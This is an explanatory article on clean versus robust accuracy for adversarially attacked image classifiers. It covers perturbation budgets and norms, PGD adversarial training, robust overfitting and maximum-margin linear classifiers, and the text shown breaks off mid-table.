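# Robust accuracy alongside clean accuracy, and the practice of reporting it at fixed perturbation budgets

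## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the perturbation budget

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when an adversary may change each input by up to a set amount, called the perturbation budget and written ε. Machine-learning researchers report robust accuracy next to ordinary test accuracy, usually at one or two fixed values of ε. Their choice of values affects how they train and rank classifiers.

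A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "frog" for a photograph. Its developers fit it to a training set of inputs whose correct labels they know, then run it on a test set of labeled inputs that they kept out of training. They need the test set because a large neural network can fit its training set perfectly, including its accidental patterns, so a good score there is poor evidence of how well it will label new inputs. Clean accuracy, which many papers call standard, natural or test accuracy, is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

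An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) recount in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that security researchers first studied the problem in spam filters and malware detectors. Others later found it in image classification, question answering and voice recognition. In photographs, the change can be too faint for a person to see.

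### Measuring the size of a change

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. An image in CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so its list has 3,072 numbers. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the image x to get x + δ.

A norm is a rule that turns δ into a single size. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest change to any one entry. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length (square the changes, add them up, take the root), and the ℓ1 norm adds up the changes regardless of sign. The ℓ0 "norm", which mathematicians would not strictly call one, counts how many entries changed. These rules can disagree wildly about which of two changes is the bigger:

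| Change to a CIFAR-10 image, values scaled 0 to 1 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 3,072 |
| One value moves from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change to a single value is about 32 times larger than the other change when measured by ℓ∞, but about 96 times smaller when measured by ℓ1. A budget therefore has to be reported with its norm. Training a network to resist one kind of change may also give little protection against another, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out in their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*.

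The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 1 becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every colour value independently, up or down, by at most 8 on the original scale, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, since the result must still be an image. The attack in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) enforces both the budget and the valid colour range after every step of its search, and the largest change in its saved images is exactly 8/255.

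The usual justification for a budget of 8/255, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) give in *RobustBench*, is that the budget should be small enough for the true label to stay the same. For example, a picture of a cat should still show a cat after every pixel value changes by 8/255. A budget of 8/255 surely meets this condition. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, put the point at which ℓ∞ noise makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable at about 0.2, or 51/255, while people can often still read MNIST's handwritten digits at 0.3. But 6/255 and 10/255 would meet the condition equally well. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) makes this objection, having found no rigorous argument in the literature for the customary values.

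Real attackers mostly don't keep their changes within a norm bound, and Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats imperfectly. They argue that a classifier that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for robustness to real attacks.

### The two definitions

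Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to input x, and y for the correct label. For a test set of n inputs,

clean accuracy = (1/n) × the number of inputs with f(x) = y

robust accuracy at ε = (1/n) × the number of inputs with f(x + δ) = y for every δ of size at most ε

The important word is "every". If a billion permitted changes leave the label alone and one flips it, the input counts as lost.

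Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The perturbation δ = 0, which changes nothing, has size zero and so lies within every budget. An input that the classifier gets wrong as it stands has already failed the robust test. It follows that

robust accuracy at ε = clean accuracy − the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that some change within ε flips

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) state the same identity in terms of errors in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Their robust error is the natural error plus a "boundary error", the share of inputs that are correctly classified but lie within ε of the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows.

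Suppose a classifier, model A, has a test set of ten inputs. For each input, here is the smallest ℓ∞ change that makes model A wrong, in units of 1/255:

0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14

The first input has a distance of zero because the model misclassifies it without any perturbation. An input counts as robust only if its distance exceeds ε, since at a distance of exactly ε the harmful change still fits within the budget.

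| ε (in units of 1/255) | Distances of the inputs still right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14 | 90% |
| 4 | 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14 | 70% |
| 8 | 9, 10, 12, 14 | 40% |
| 12 | 14 | 10% |

At ε = 8/255 the attacker can flip five of the nine inputs that model A gets right, so by the identity its robust accuracy is 90% − 50% = 40%.

A paper that tested model A only at 8/255 would report 90% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy. Very different classifiers could produce those numbers. The four surviving inputs might all have distances of 9, in which case robust accuracy would drop to zero at 9/255, or they might all have distances of 50. The full list of distances gives a robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε. Two classifiers' curves can cross, so the one with higher robust accuracy at 4/255 may have lower robust accuracy at 8/255.

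One can also avoid choosing ε by averaging the distances, a measure that Carlini and colleagues and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues both describe. For model A the average is 6.8 steps, but this single number hides the spread of the ten distances just as thoroughly.

### Why practitioners want both

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, call robust accuracy "a complementary generalization metric" to test accuracy. Generalisation is performance on data not used to fit the model. Users want to know how likely the classifier is to be right about the next input from the same source, both with and without an attacker interfering, and unseen data can be used to estimate each probability.

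Unseen data matter even more for robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 by attacking it throughout training and fitting it to the attacked images. The network fully fitted the training set, including the attacked images. Its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower than on attacked training images, although it still classified about 87% of unmodified test images correctly. Longer training can widen this gap. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes "robust overfitting", in which the loss on attacked training data keeps improving while robust performance on test data declines.

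Both figures are needed because either one alone can favour a classifier with a serious weakness. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has a robust accuracy equal to its clean accuracy at every ε, because no perturbation can change its answer. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are of equal size, that accuracy is 10%. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports an ordinary network, trained without any defence, with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255. Robust accuracy alone would rank the "cat" classifier above this network, while clean accuracy alone would not show that an attacker can defeat the network on every test image.

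Zhang and colleagues built a small mathematical example in which clean and robust accuracy differ as much as possible. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into slices of width ε, with the correct label alternating from slice to slice. A classifier that follows the slices exactly makes no clean errors, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a slice with the other label. A constant classifier has a clean error and a robust error of 50% each. The example proves that the two measures need not agree in general, but it is a little unfair because the *true* label also changes within the perturbation budget, which the choice of ε for photographs should rule out.

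Carlini and colleagues list three reasons for caring about robustness. The first is that somebody may attack the system, for instance to slip malware past a detector. The second is worst-case testing. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an adversary looks for it directly. The third is scientific. Networks that match people on clean images do far worse than people on attacked ones, which suggests that networks and people make decisions differently.

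Clean accuracy still matters. Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are rare and the errors they cause do little harm, *any* loss of clean accuracy may be too much. If the attacker has the same budget against both networks and all errors are equally harmful, rough arithmetic on the figures above shows that the attack-trained network (87% clean, 47% robust) gets more inputs right overall than the undefended one (about 95% and 0%) only when the attacker reaches more than about one input in seven. A spam filter may well be attacked that often, but a program that sorts holiday photographs almost certainly isn't, so the undefended network would suit it better unless a mistake on an attacked input does far more harm than an ordinary one.

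According to Faghri and colleagues, practitioners prefer a classifier that is accurate on the test set and, beyond that, as robust as possible. This preference is awkward to express in the usual training objective, the saddle-point formulation, because it minimises the average loss on the worst perturbation within an ε that someone must choose beforehand.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

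The distances were given for Model A, but they aren't given for real classifiers. Showing that a CIFAR-10 image is robust at 8/255 means showing that no permitted change to the image changes its predicted class. With whole-number colour values, each of the image's 3,072 entries has up to 17 options, which gives up to roughly 10^3780 candidate images, too many to check one by one. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

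Researchers run an attack, an algorithm that searches for a harmful perturbation. The standard one for ℓ∞ is projected gradient descent. It calculates how the classifier's loss, the penalty for a wrong answer, responds to each colour value, shifts every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any value that has left the budget back within it, and repeats. Undefended networks are very easy to fool this way. *Stop Walking in Circles!* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on a standard network for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, typically succeeded after three steps at a budget of 4/255.

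When an attack succeeds, anyone can verify the result by checking that the altered image is within the budget and running the classifier on it. When an attack fails, a harmful change may still exist that the search missed. Suppose an attack on model A at ε = 8/255 finds the harmful changes at distances 2, 3, 5 and 6 but misses the one at 7. The reported robust accuracy is then 50%, against a true 40%. No attack can push the reported figure below 40%, because the inputs at distances 9 and above have no harmful change within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is therefore always at least as high as the true figure for the same test inputs, and a stronger attack can only bring it closer to that figure. The same holds when researchers run several attacks and count an input as not robust if any of them succeeds.

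Missed perturbations always make the measured robust accuracy too high, and a larger test set does not correct this. Sampling error, which affects any test score, can move the measured accuracy in either direction. It is about half a percentage point with 10,000 test images and shrinks as more are added.

A weak attack can make robust accuracy look much higher than it is. Carlini and colleagues wrote their guide because other researchers had quickly refuted most published defences, often by running a better attack. Some of the checks they recommend can be done without knowing the true robust accuracy. If an attack succeeds less often when the budget grows, the attack is faulty. And at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same plain grey. The classifier must then give every image the same label, so any claim of better-than-chance accuracy at that budget must be wrong.

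Even with a sound attack, evaluators must decide when to stop it. Doldo and colleagues found that some images are misclassified only after thousands of steps. They also found that when projected gradient descent fails on an image, it often returns to a perturbation it has already tried and then repeats the same loop forever. Stopping when a loop is detected saves a lot of computation without changing the measured robust accuracy, but a different attack might still succeed on those images.

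Certified methods prove for some inputs that no harmful change exists within ε, and the share of inputs with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave these bounds out of their benchmark because they often fall far below the true value, especially for networks trained without the certification, and because the upper bounds from attacks are usually much tighter.

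## Madry and colleagues' networks of 2017: training and testing at one budget

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern of training a network at one budget, attacking it at the same budget, and reporting the result alongside its clean accuracy. The budgets were ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, both in ℓ∞. The CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 46%, and the top entry on the public ranking RobustBench has since reached 73.71% at the same budget. The paper's training objective and CIFAR-10 budget remain in use.

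### The saddle-point formulation

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small. Mądry and colleagues let an adversary change each input before the loss is computed:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here D is the distribution of inputs and labels, E is the average over that distribution, and S is the set of permitted perturbations. In their experiments, S contains every δ whose ℓ∞ norm is at most ε. The inner maximum is the loss on the worst permitted version of an input, so finding it means attacking the network. The outer minimization is the search for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

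Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1939. In the ICLR version of their paper, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) credit three papers from 2015 with first writing down the objective for adversarial examples. The methods in those papers approximated the inner maximum very crudely, mostly with a single step, and a network trained that way can still be fooled by an attack that takes many steps.

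The objective is attractive because it doesn't depend on any particular attack. If ρ(θ) is close to zero, hardly any input has a permitted perturbation that fools the network, however the attacker searches for one. In the 2017 abstract, Madry and colleagues went further and described a guarantee that "would protect against any adversary". They narrowed this in the conference version to a well-defined class of adversaries, which is the accurate claim, since the objective doesn't constrain how the network responds to perturbations outside S.

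### Adversarial training step by step

Computing the inner maximum exactly is out of reach for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack described earlier. For each small batch of training images, adversarial training does the following:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every value in the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
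3. Move any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the nearest permitted value. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k steps are complete.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the perturbed images with respect to the weights, and change the weights slightly so that this loss falls.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where sgn keeps only the sign of each entry and Π is the projection back into the budget.

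For CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. For example, a red value of 120 might randomly start at 125. If the gradient is positive for two steps, the value rises to 127 and then to 129, which is more than 8 from 120, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the value drops to 126. Each step updates all 3,072 values in the image this way. The label stays the same, so the network learns to classify a perturbed image of a cat as "cat". Each time the image recurs in training, the attack starts from a new random point and uses the network's current weights.

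Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training against k steps takes k + 1 times as long. Training took 8 times as long for the CIFAR-10 network, which used 7 steps, and 41 times as long for the MNIST network, which used 40.

Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, but changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so it isn't obvious that the step is legitimate. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation still gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because the networks contain units whose output has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Madry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked training images kept falling during training.

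Madry and colleagues also had to show that PGD comes close to the true maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. For five images from each dataset, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at peaks far apart, but the loss at those peaks was nearly the same, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. They conceded that an isolated, much higher peak could still exist where such attacks rarely find it.

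### What the networks scored

On MNIST, an ordinarily trained network classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly, but 6.4% after the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes one step of size ε. The adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 98.8%, 0.4 points lower. Its measured robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 fell as the attack used more steps and restarts, from 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from one random start to 91.8% against 100 steps and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

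Robustness was much more expensive on CIFAR-10. The authors trained a standard-width network and one with layers ten times wider, and tested both on all 10,000 test images at ε = 8/255:

| Network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard width | PGD images | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
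| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

For the wide network, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Extra width increased both clean and robust accuracy, but it increased clean accuracy far more. Some very small MNIST networks that could have learned the digits from clean images gave every image the same label when Madry and colleagues trained them against PGD.

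The network trained on FGSM images shows why the choice of attack matters. Its accuracy under FGSM was higher than its clean accuracy. True robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so FGSM was missing harmful perturbations, and PGD found one for every test image. The network had learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that FGSM makes.

These attacks require access to the network's weights. An attacker without that access can build perturbations on a separately trained copy and try them on the original. Against this weaker attack, robust accuracy was 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10.

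Attack-based scores are upper bounds, and other researchers have had years to lower these. Madry and colleagues ran a public contest, *mnist challenge* (2017), in which anyone could submit attacks on an MNIST network trained in the same way. The leaderboard for attackers with access to the weights opened in November 2017 at 89.62%, and the best submission, from August 2021, lowered it to 88.00%. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists their method at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, a little below the original 45.8%. The conjecture about PGD has therefore held up rather well for these networks.

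### Why 0.3 and 8/255, and what happens at other budgets

Mądry and colleagues say that S should capture "perceptual similarity between images". They take the ℓ∞ ball from earlier work as a natural choice and leave better notions of similarity to future research. They give no argument for the MNIST budget of 0.3 (about 76/255) or the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and they don't explain why the first is nearly ten times the second. The only limit they argue for is 0.5, because of the all-grey image described earlier. They make this argument in objecting to an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

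Madry and colleagues also tested their networks at other budgets, up to about 30/255 for CIFAR-10, without retraining them. They note that accuracy at smaller budgets was equal or better, as it must be for any classifier. More informatively, the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just beyond 0.3, its training budget. A reader who saw only the score at 0.3 would not know about this drop.

The MNIST network's first layer suggests a reason. It had 32 filters, small pattern detectors that scan the image, but adversarial training left only three in use. Each of the three had a single nonzero weight, so it only compared one pixel with a threshold. If a pixel is far enough below the threshold, no change within the budget affects the filter's output. Most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white, so these filters can erase most of the attacker's changes. But once the budget is large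 enough to push black pixels over the threshold, the protection probably fails for many pixels at once.

Thresholds may also have made the network look more robust than it was in another test. Madry and colleagues attacked it with perturbations bounded in ℓ2, a kind not used in training, and it kept good accuracy even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, where some of the altered digits could confuse a person. But PGD relies on gradients, and a filter that doesn't respond to a pixel has zero gradient there. An attack that doesn't depend on gradients might well have found perturbations that PGD missed.

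### Robust accuracy on unseen images

The saddle-point objective averages over D, every input that the source could produce. A developer has only a sample of these, so they minimise the worst-case loss on the training images and hope that the result carries over to new ones. In the 2018 version, Mądry and colleagues report that both the MNIST network and the wide CIFAR-10 network reached 100% robust accuracy against PGD on their training sets, but PGD still fooled the CIFAR-10 network on more than half of the test images.

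The robust generalisation gap is the difference between training and test performance under attack. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, it was 50 points. The same training on MNIST gave about 90% robust accuracy on test images, with only a small gap.

Schmidt and colleagues suspect that the large gap on CIFAR-10 comes from a shortage of data, and they prove that robustness can require more data in a simple mathematical model. Each input is a list of d numbers with a label y of +1 or −1. The input equals y times a fixed list θ*, whose entries are typically around 1 in size, plus random noise of size about d^(1/4) in every entry. For large d, the noise is much larger than the signal in any single entry, but a classifier can add up weak evidence from all d entries. A linear classifier, which scores an input by a weighted sum of its entries, can be built from one labeled example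 and have a clean error of at most 1%.

Rough arithmetic shows why one example doesn't suffice under attack. Multiply each of n training examples by its label and use the average as the classifier's weights. Every weight is then the true entry of θ* plus leftover noise of about d^(1/4)/√n. On a new input, the true entries contribute about d to the score in favour of the correct label. An attacker who shifts every entry by ε, each in the harmful direction, lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. As long as noise makes up most of the weights, that comes to about ε · d · d^(1/4)/√n. The correct label stays ahead only if

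n > ε² √d

up to a constant factor. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no cleverer method gets around this. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, again up to a constant, *every* learning algorithm has a robust error close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. An image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 entries, for which √d is about 55. It would be a mistake to read this as "55 times more photographs", because the theorem leaves its constants open and photographs are nothing like two clouds of random noise.

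Their second model explains the MNIST result. When every input entry is either +1 or −1, a classifier can round each one before using it, which removes small perturbations completely, so it needs no more data for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. The thresholds in the MNIST network worked in much the same way. Colour photographs have no such gap between two extreme values, so success on MNIST was a poor predictor of success on them. Schmidt and colleagues also varied the size of the training set for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and found that clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. The leading RobustBench entry, which was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, is consistent with robust accuracy needing more data, although its network is also much larger than those of 2017.

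### Robust overfitting

Part of the gap comes from training for too long. Developers of ordinary networks usually train for as long as they can, because clean test performance tends to keep improving even after the network fits its training set perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on the test set throughout. It peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the size of the weight updates, and then declined to 48.6% by the end. This robust overfitting appeared on all four datasets that they tried:

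| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust test accuracy during training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, with 100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The remedy is to stop training early and keep the best checkpoint. Choosing that checkpoint by test accuracy makes the "best" column slightly too favourable, and Rice and colleagues note that a proper procedure would use separate held-out images. But this bias can hardly explain a difference of eight points on CIFAR-10.

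The finding also changed how researchers should interpret progress since 2017. Zhang and colleagues had proposed the training method TRADES as an improvement on plain adversarial training, and reported a robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues matched this by stopping plain adversarial training early. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%, so most of its apparent advantage had come from early stopping. The two methods remain nearly tied under the stronger AutoAttack, for which RobustBench lists 53.42% for the early-stopped network and 53.08% for TRADES, though the early-stopped network is twice as wide.

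Rice and colleagues tried other standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights, masking parts of the training images and blending images together. None of these did significantly better by itself than stopping early. Adding unlabeled images sometimes did, but the results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next. Early stopping also requires the developer to choose the budget ε twice, once for the attack during training and once for the robust accuracy that decides when to stop, and a different budget might favour stopping at a different moment.

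Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that large enough networks exist that fit the attacked training data almost perfectly without ruining robust accuracy, provided the classes are well separated and the budget and data meet certain conditions. Some robust generalisation gap is still inevitable. Because the proof constructs these networks directly, it doesn't show that adversarial training would find one, and adversarial training didn't do so in Rice and colleagues' experiments.

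The gap also depends on the budget. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet at budgets from 0 (ordinary training) to 8/255. The gap was already large at 2/255 and kept growing with ε. They also derive an upper bound on the gap from how much replacing one training example changes the trained network, and this bound grows with ε too. The measurements are better evidence than the bound, because an upper bound can rise while the gap stays the same, and the derivation assumes a smoother loss than many common networks have.

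## Linear classifiers: when the largest achievable budget can be computed

Adversarial training requires choosing ε before knowing what budget the classifier could withstand. Too small a value may leave the classifier less robust than it could have been, and too large a value lowers its accuracy. Faghri and colleagues raise this objection to the saddle-point formulation and show that it can be fully resolved for linear classifiers whose training data meet one condition.

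The score of a linear classifier is again a weighted sum of the input's entries, here plus a constant b. The classifier answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the training data are linearly separable, meaning that at least one linear classifier gets every training point right, one can compute the maximal ε, the largest budget at which some linear classifier still does so.

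The saddle-point formulation doesn't lead to this value. At ε = 0 the attacker can't change anything, so the formulation reduces to ordinary training. When ε is so large that every possible input lies within the budget of every training point, the attacker can replace any training point with the input to which the classifier most confidently gives the wrong label. The best classifier then gives every input the same score, which favours whichever label is more common in the training set.

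### Three points on a line

Suppose the training set has a negative point at −1 and positive points at 3 and 5. A linear classifier on a line has one weight w and a constant b, and its label changes at the boundary −b/w. If the boundary is at 1, it is 2 away from the negative point and 2 away from the nearest positive one. Moving it in either direction brings it closer to one of them, so the maximal ε is 2. (Strictly, 2 is a limit. With a budget of exactly 2 the attacker can reach the boundary itself, where the score is zero.)

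When the classifier is trained at ε = 1, the attacker can move the negative point up to 0 and the nearest positive point down to 2, so any boundary between 0 and 2 still gets every attacked point right. Multiplying w and b by the same large number keeps the boundary in place but increases the magnitude of every score, which drives the loss towards zero. The loss can therefore approach zero with the boundary at 0.01 just as it can with the boundary at 1, although at 0.01 a change of just over 1.01 flips the negative point. The objective guarantees a radius of only 1, half of what was achievable.

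Overshooting is worse. The table below uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the score times the correct label. The boundaries for 2.2 and 2.4 come from solving the minimisation numerically.

| Training ε | Boundaries that minimise the worst-case loss | Radius guaranteed around all three points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anywhere between −1 and 3 | 0 |
| 1 | Anywhere between 0 and 2 | 1 |
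| 1.9 | Anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 2.2 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| 2.4 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 or more | None: the score is constant | None: the negative point is wrong |

A developer who guesses 2.4 instead of 2 loses 90% of the achievable radius. At 2.5 and above, the optimal weight is zero and every input gets the score ln 2, about 0.69. This score corresponds to a probability of 2/3 for the positive label, which is the share of positive points, so the classifier is right on two points out of three.

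The threshold of 2.5 is the value of ε at which a small positive weight w stops reducing the loss. Such a weight changes the three worst-case scores by (1 − ε)w, (3 − ε)w and (5 − ε)w. At the constant solution, the loss is twice as sensitive to the negative point as to each positive one, so the reduction in loss is proportional to 2(1 − ε) + (3 − ε) + (5 − ε) = 10 − 4ε, which reaches zero at ε = 2.5.

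The change at the maximal ε is general. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that below the maximal ε, a linear classifier can bring the worst-case exponential loss arbitrarily close to zero by using ever larger weights. Above it, a single finite set of weights is optimal, and the problem is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on weight size.

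### Making ε the quantity to maximise

Faghri and colleagues take their alternative from a 2009 textbook on robust optimisation by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski. A maximally robust classifier is a solution to

maximise ε over all classifiers f of the chosen kind, subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ + δ) > 0 for every training point i and every δ of size at most ε

Here f(x) is the score and yᵢ is +1 or −1. The problem maximises ε, so nobody has to choose it in advance. The definition doesn't involve a loss function. It requires every training point to be classified correctly, so clean accuracy on the training set is 100%.

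The definition still ranges over every possible perturbation δ, but for a linear classifier we can eliminate δ. The score of an attacked input is w·x + b + w·δ, so the attacker can change it only through w·δ. The most they can shift the score away from the correct class is ε‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual of the norm used to measure δ, applied to w.

If a linear classifier has weights (3, −4), an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move both input entries by ε in the harmful direction, changing the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. With an ℓ1 budget, the two moves can total only ε, so the attacker puts all of it on the entry with the larger absolute weight and changes the score by 4ε. An ℓ2 budget gives √(3² + 4²)ε = 5ε. In each case, the change is ε times the dual norm of the weights, where ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other and ℓ2 is its own dual.

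A training point withstands every attack within the budget if yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > ε‖w‖∗. Dividing by ‖w‖∗ gives the largest ε that the classifier can withstand:

largest ε = the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) / ‖w‖∗ over the training points

The largest perturbation budget that a linear classifier can withstand on its training data is its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, measured in the attacker's norm. The most robust linear classifier is therefore the maximum-margin classifier, which statisticians studied long before adversarial attacks on neural networks.

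A third version is the easiest to solve. Multiplying w and b by a positive number doesn't change the classifier, so one can scale them until the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is exactly 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖∗, and the largest margin comes from the smallest weights:

minimise ‖w‖∗ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i

In the three-point example, the nearest points on either side give the constraints w − b ≥ 1 and 3w + b ≥ 1. Adding them gives 4w ≥ 2, so the smallest possible weight is 1/2. The maximal ε is therefore 1/(1/2) = 2, and b = −1/2 puts the boundary at 1. Standard software can solve the same problem with thousands of weights because it is convex, which means every local optimum is also a global one.

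### How averaging can lose the best classifier

Adversarial training with the maximal ε doesn't necessarily find this classifier. Faghri and colleagues point out that the saddle-point objective averages over training points, so a large gain on many points can outweigh an error on one.

Suppose there are 100 training points. Classifier A gets all of them right under attack, but with a worst-case score of only 0.1 on each, so its total logistic loss is about 64.4. Classifier B has a worst-case score of 3 on 99 points, for a total loss of about 4.8 on those points, and gets the last point wrong. If the loss on that point is below 59.6, B has the lower objective value. B is still not a maximally robust classifier, because the definition requires every point to be classified correctly.

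The three-point example shows the problem exactly if the positive point at 5 moves to 3. The maximal ε is still 2. Under attack at ε = 2, the scores multiplied by their labels are −s for the negative point and s for each positive one, where s = w + b. The loss depends only on s and is smallest at s = ln 2, which any w can reach with a suitable b. The minimum loss is therefore the same for w = 10, which puts the boundary at 0.93, close to the best position, and for w = 0, which labels everything positive.

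This tie occurs only at the maximal ε. If the developer trains at 1.99, larger weights bring the loss of the correct classifiers towards zero, while a classifier that gets the negative point wrong always has a logistic loss of at least ln 2 on that point. Faghri and colleagues assume that the smallest achievable loss is above zero, which is true for linear classifiers on separable data only when ε is at or above the maximal value. The objection should matter more when something else keeps the scores small, such as a penalty on the weights or a short training run.

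### What the choice of optimiser adds

When there are more weights than training points, infinitely many linear classifiers usually fit the training set. The loss alone doesn't determine which one training produces, so the outcome depends on the optimiser, the rule for changing the weights at each step. Researchers call an optimiser's tendency to produce some of these classifiers rather than others its implicit bias.

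Faghri and colleagues use a theorem that Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 for steepest descent, a family of optimisers that differ in how they measure the size of a step. Each takes the step that lowers the loss most for its size. With the ℓ2 norm, this is ordinary gradient descent. With ℓ∞, a step's size is the largest change to any weight, so every weight moves by that amount (sign gradient descent). With ℓ1, the size is the sum of the absolute changes, so the whole step goes to the weight with the largest gradient (coordinate descent).

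The theorem shows that, on separable data with the exponential loss, the margin divided by the weights' size in the optimiser's own norm approaches its maximum. By the equivalence above, the classifier therefore approaches maximum robustness to attacks in the *dual* norm, without any adversarial training.

A small example shows the three outcomes. Suppose the training set has a positive point at (2, 1) and a negative point at (−2, −1), the constant b is zero, and both weights start at zero. Each optimiser then moves the weights in a fixed direction, and the formula for the margin gives the largest budget that the resulting classifier can withstand:

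| Optimiser | Direction of the weights | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget | ℓ1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
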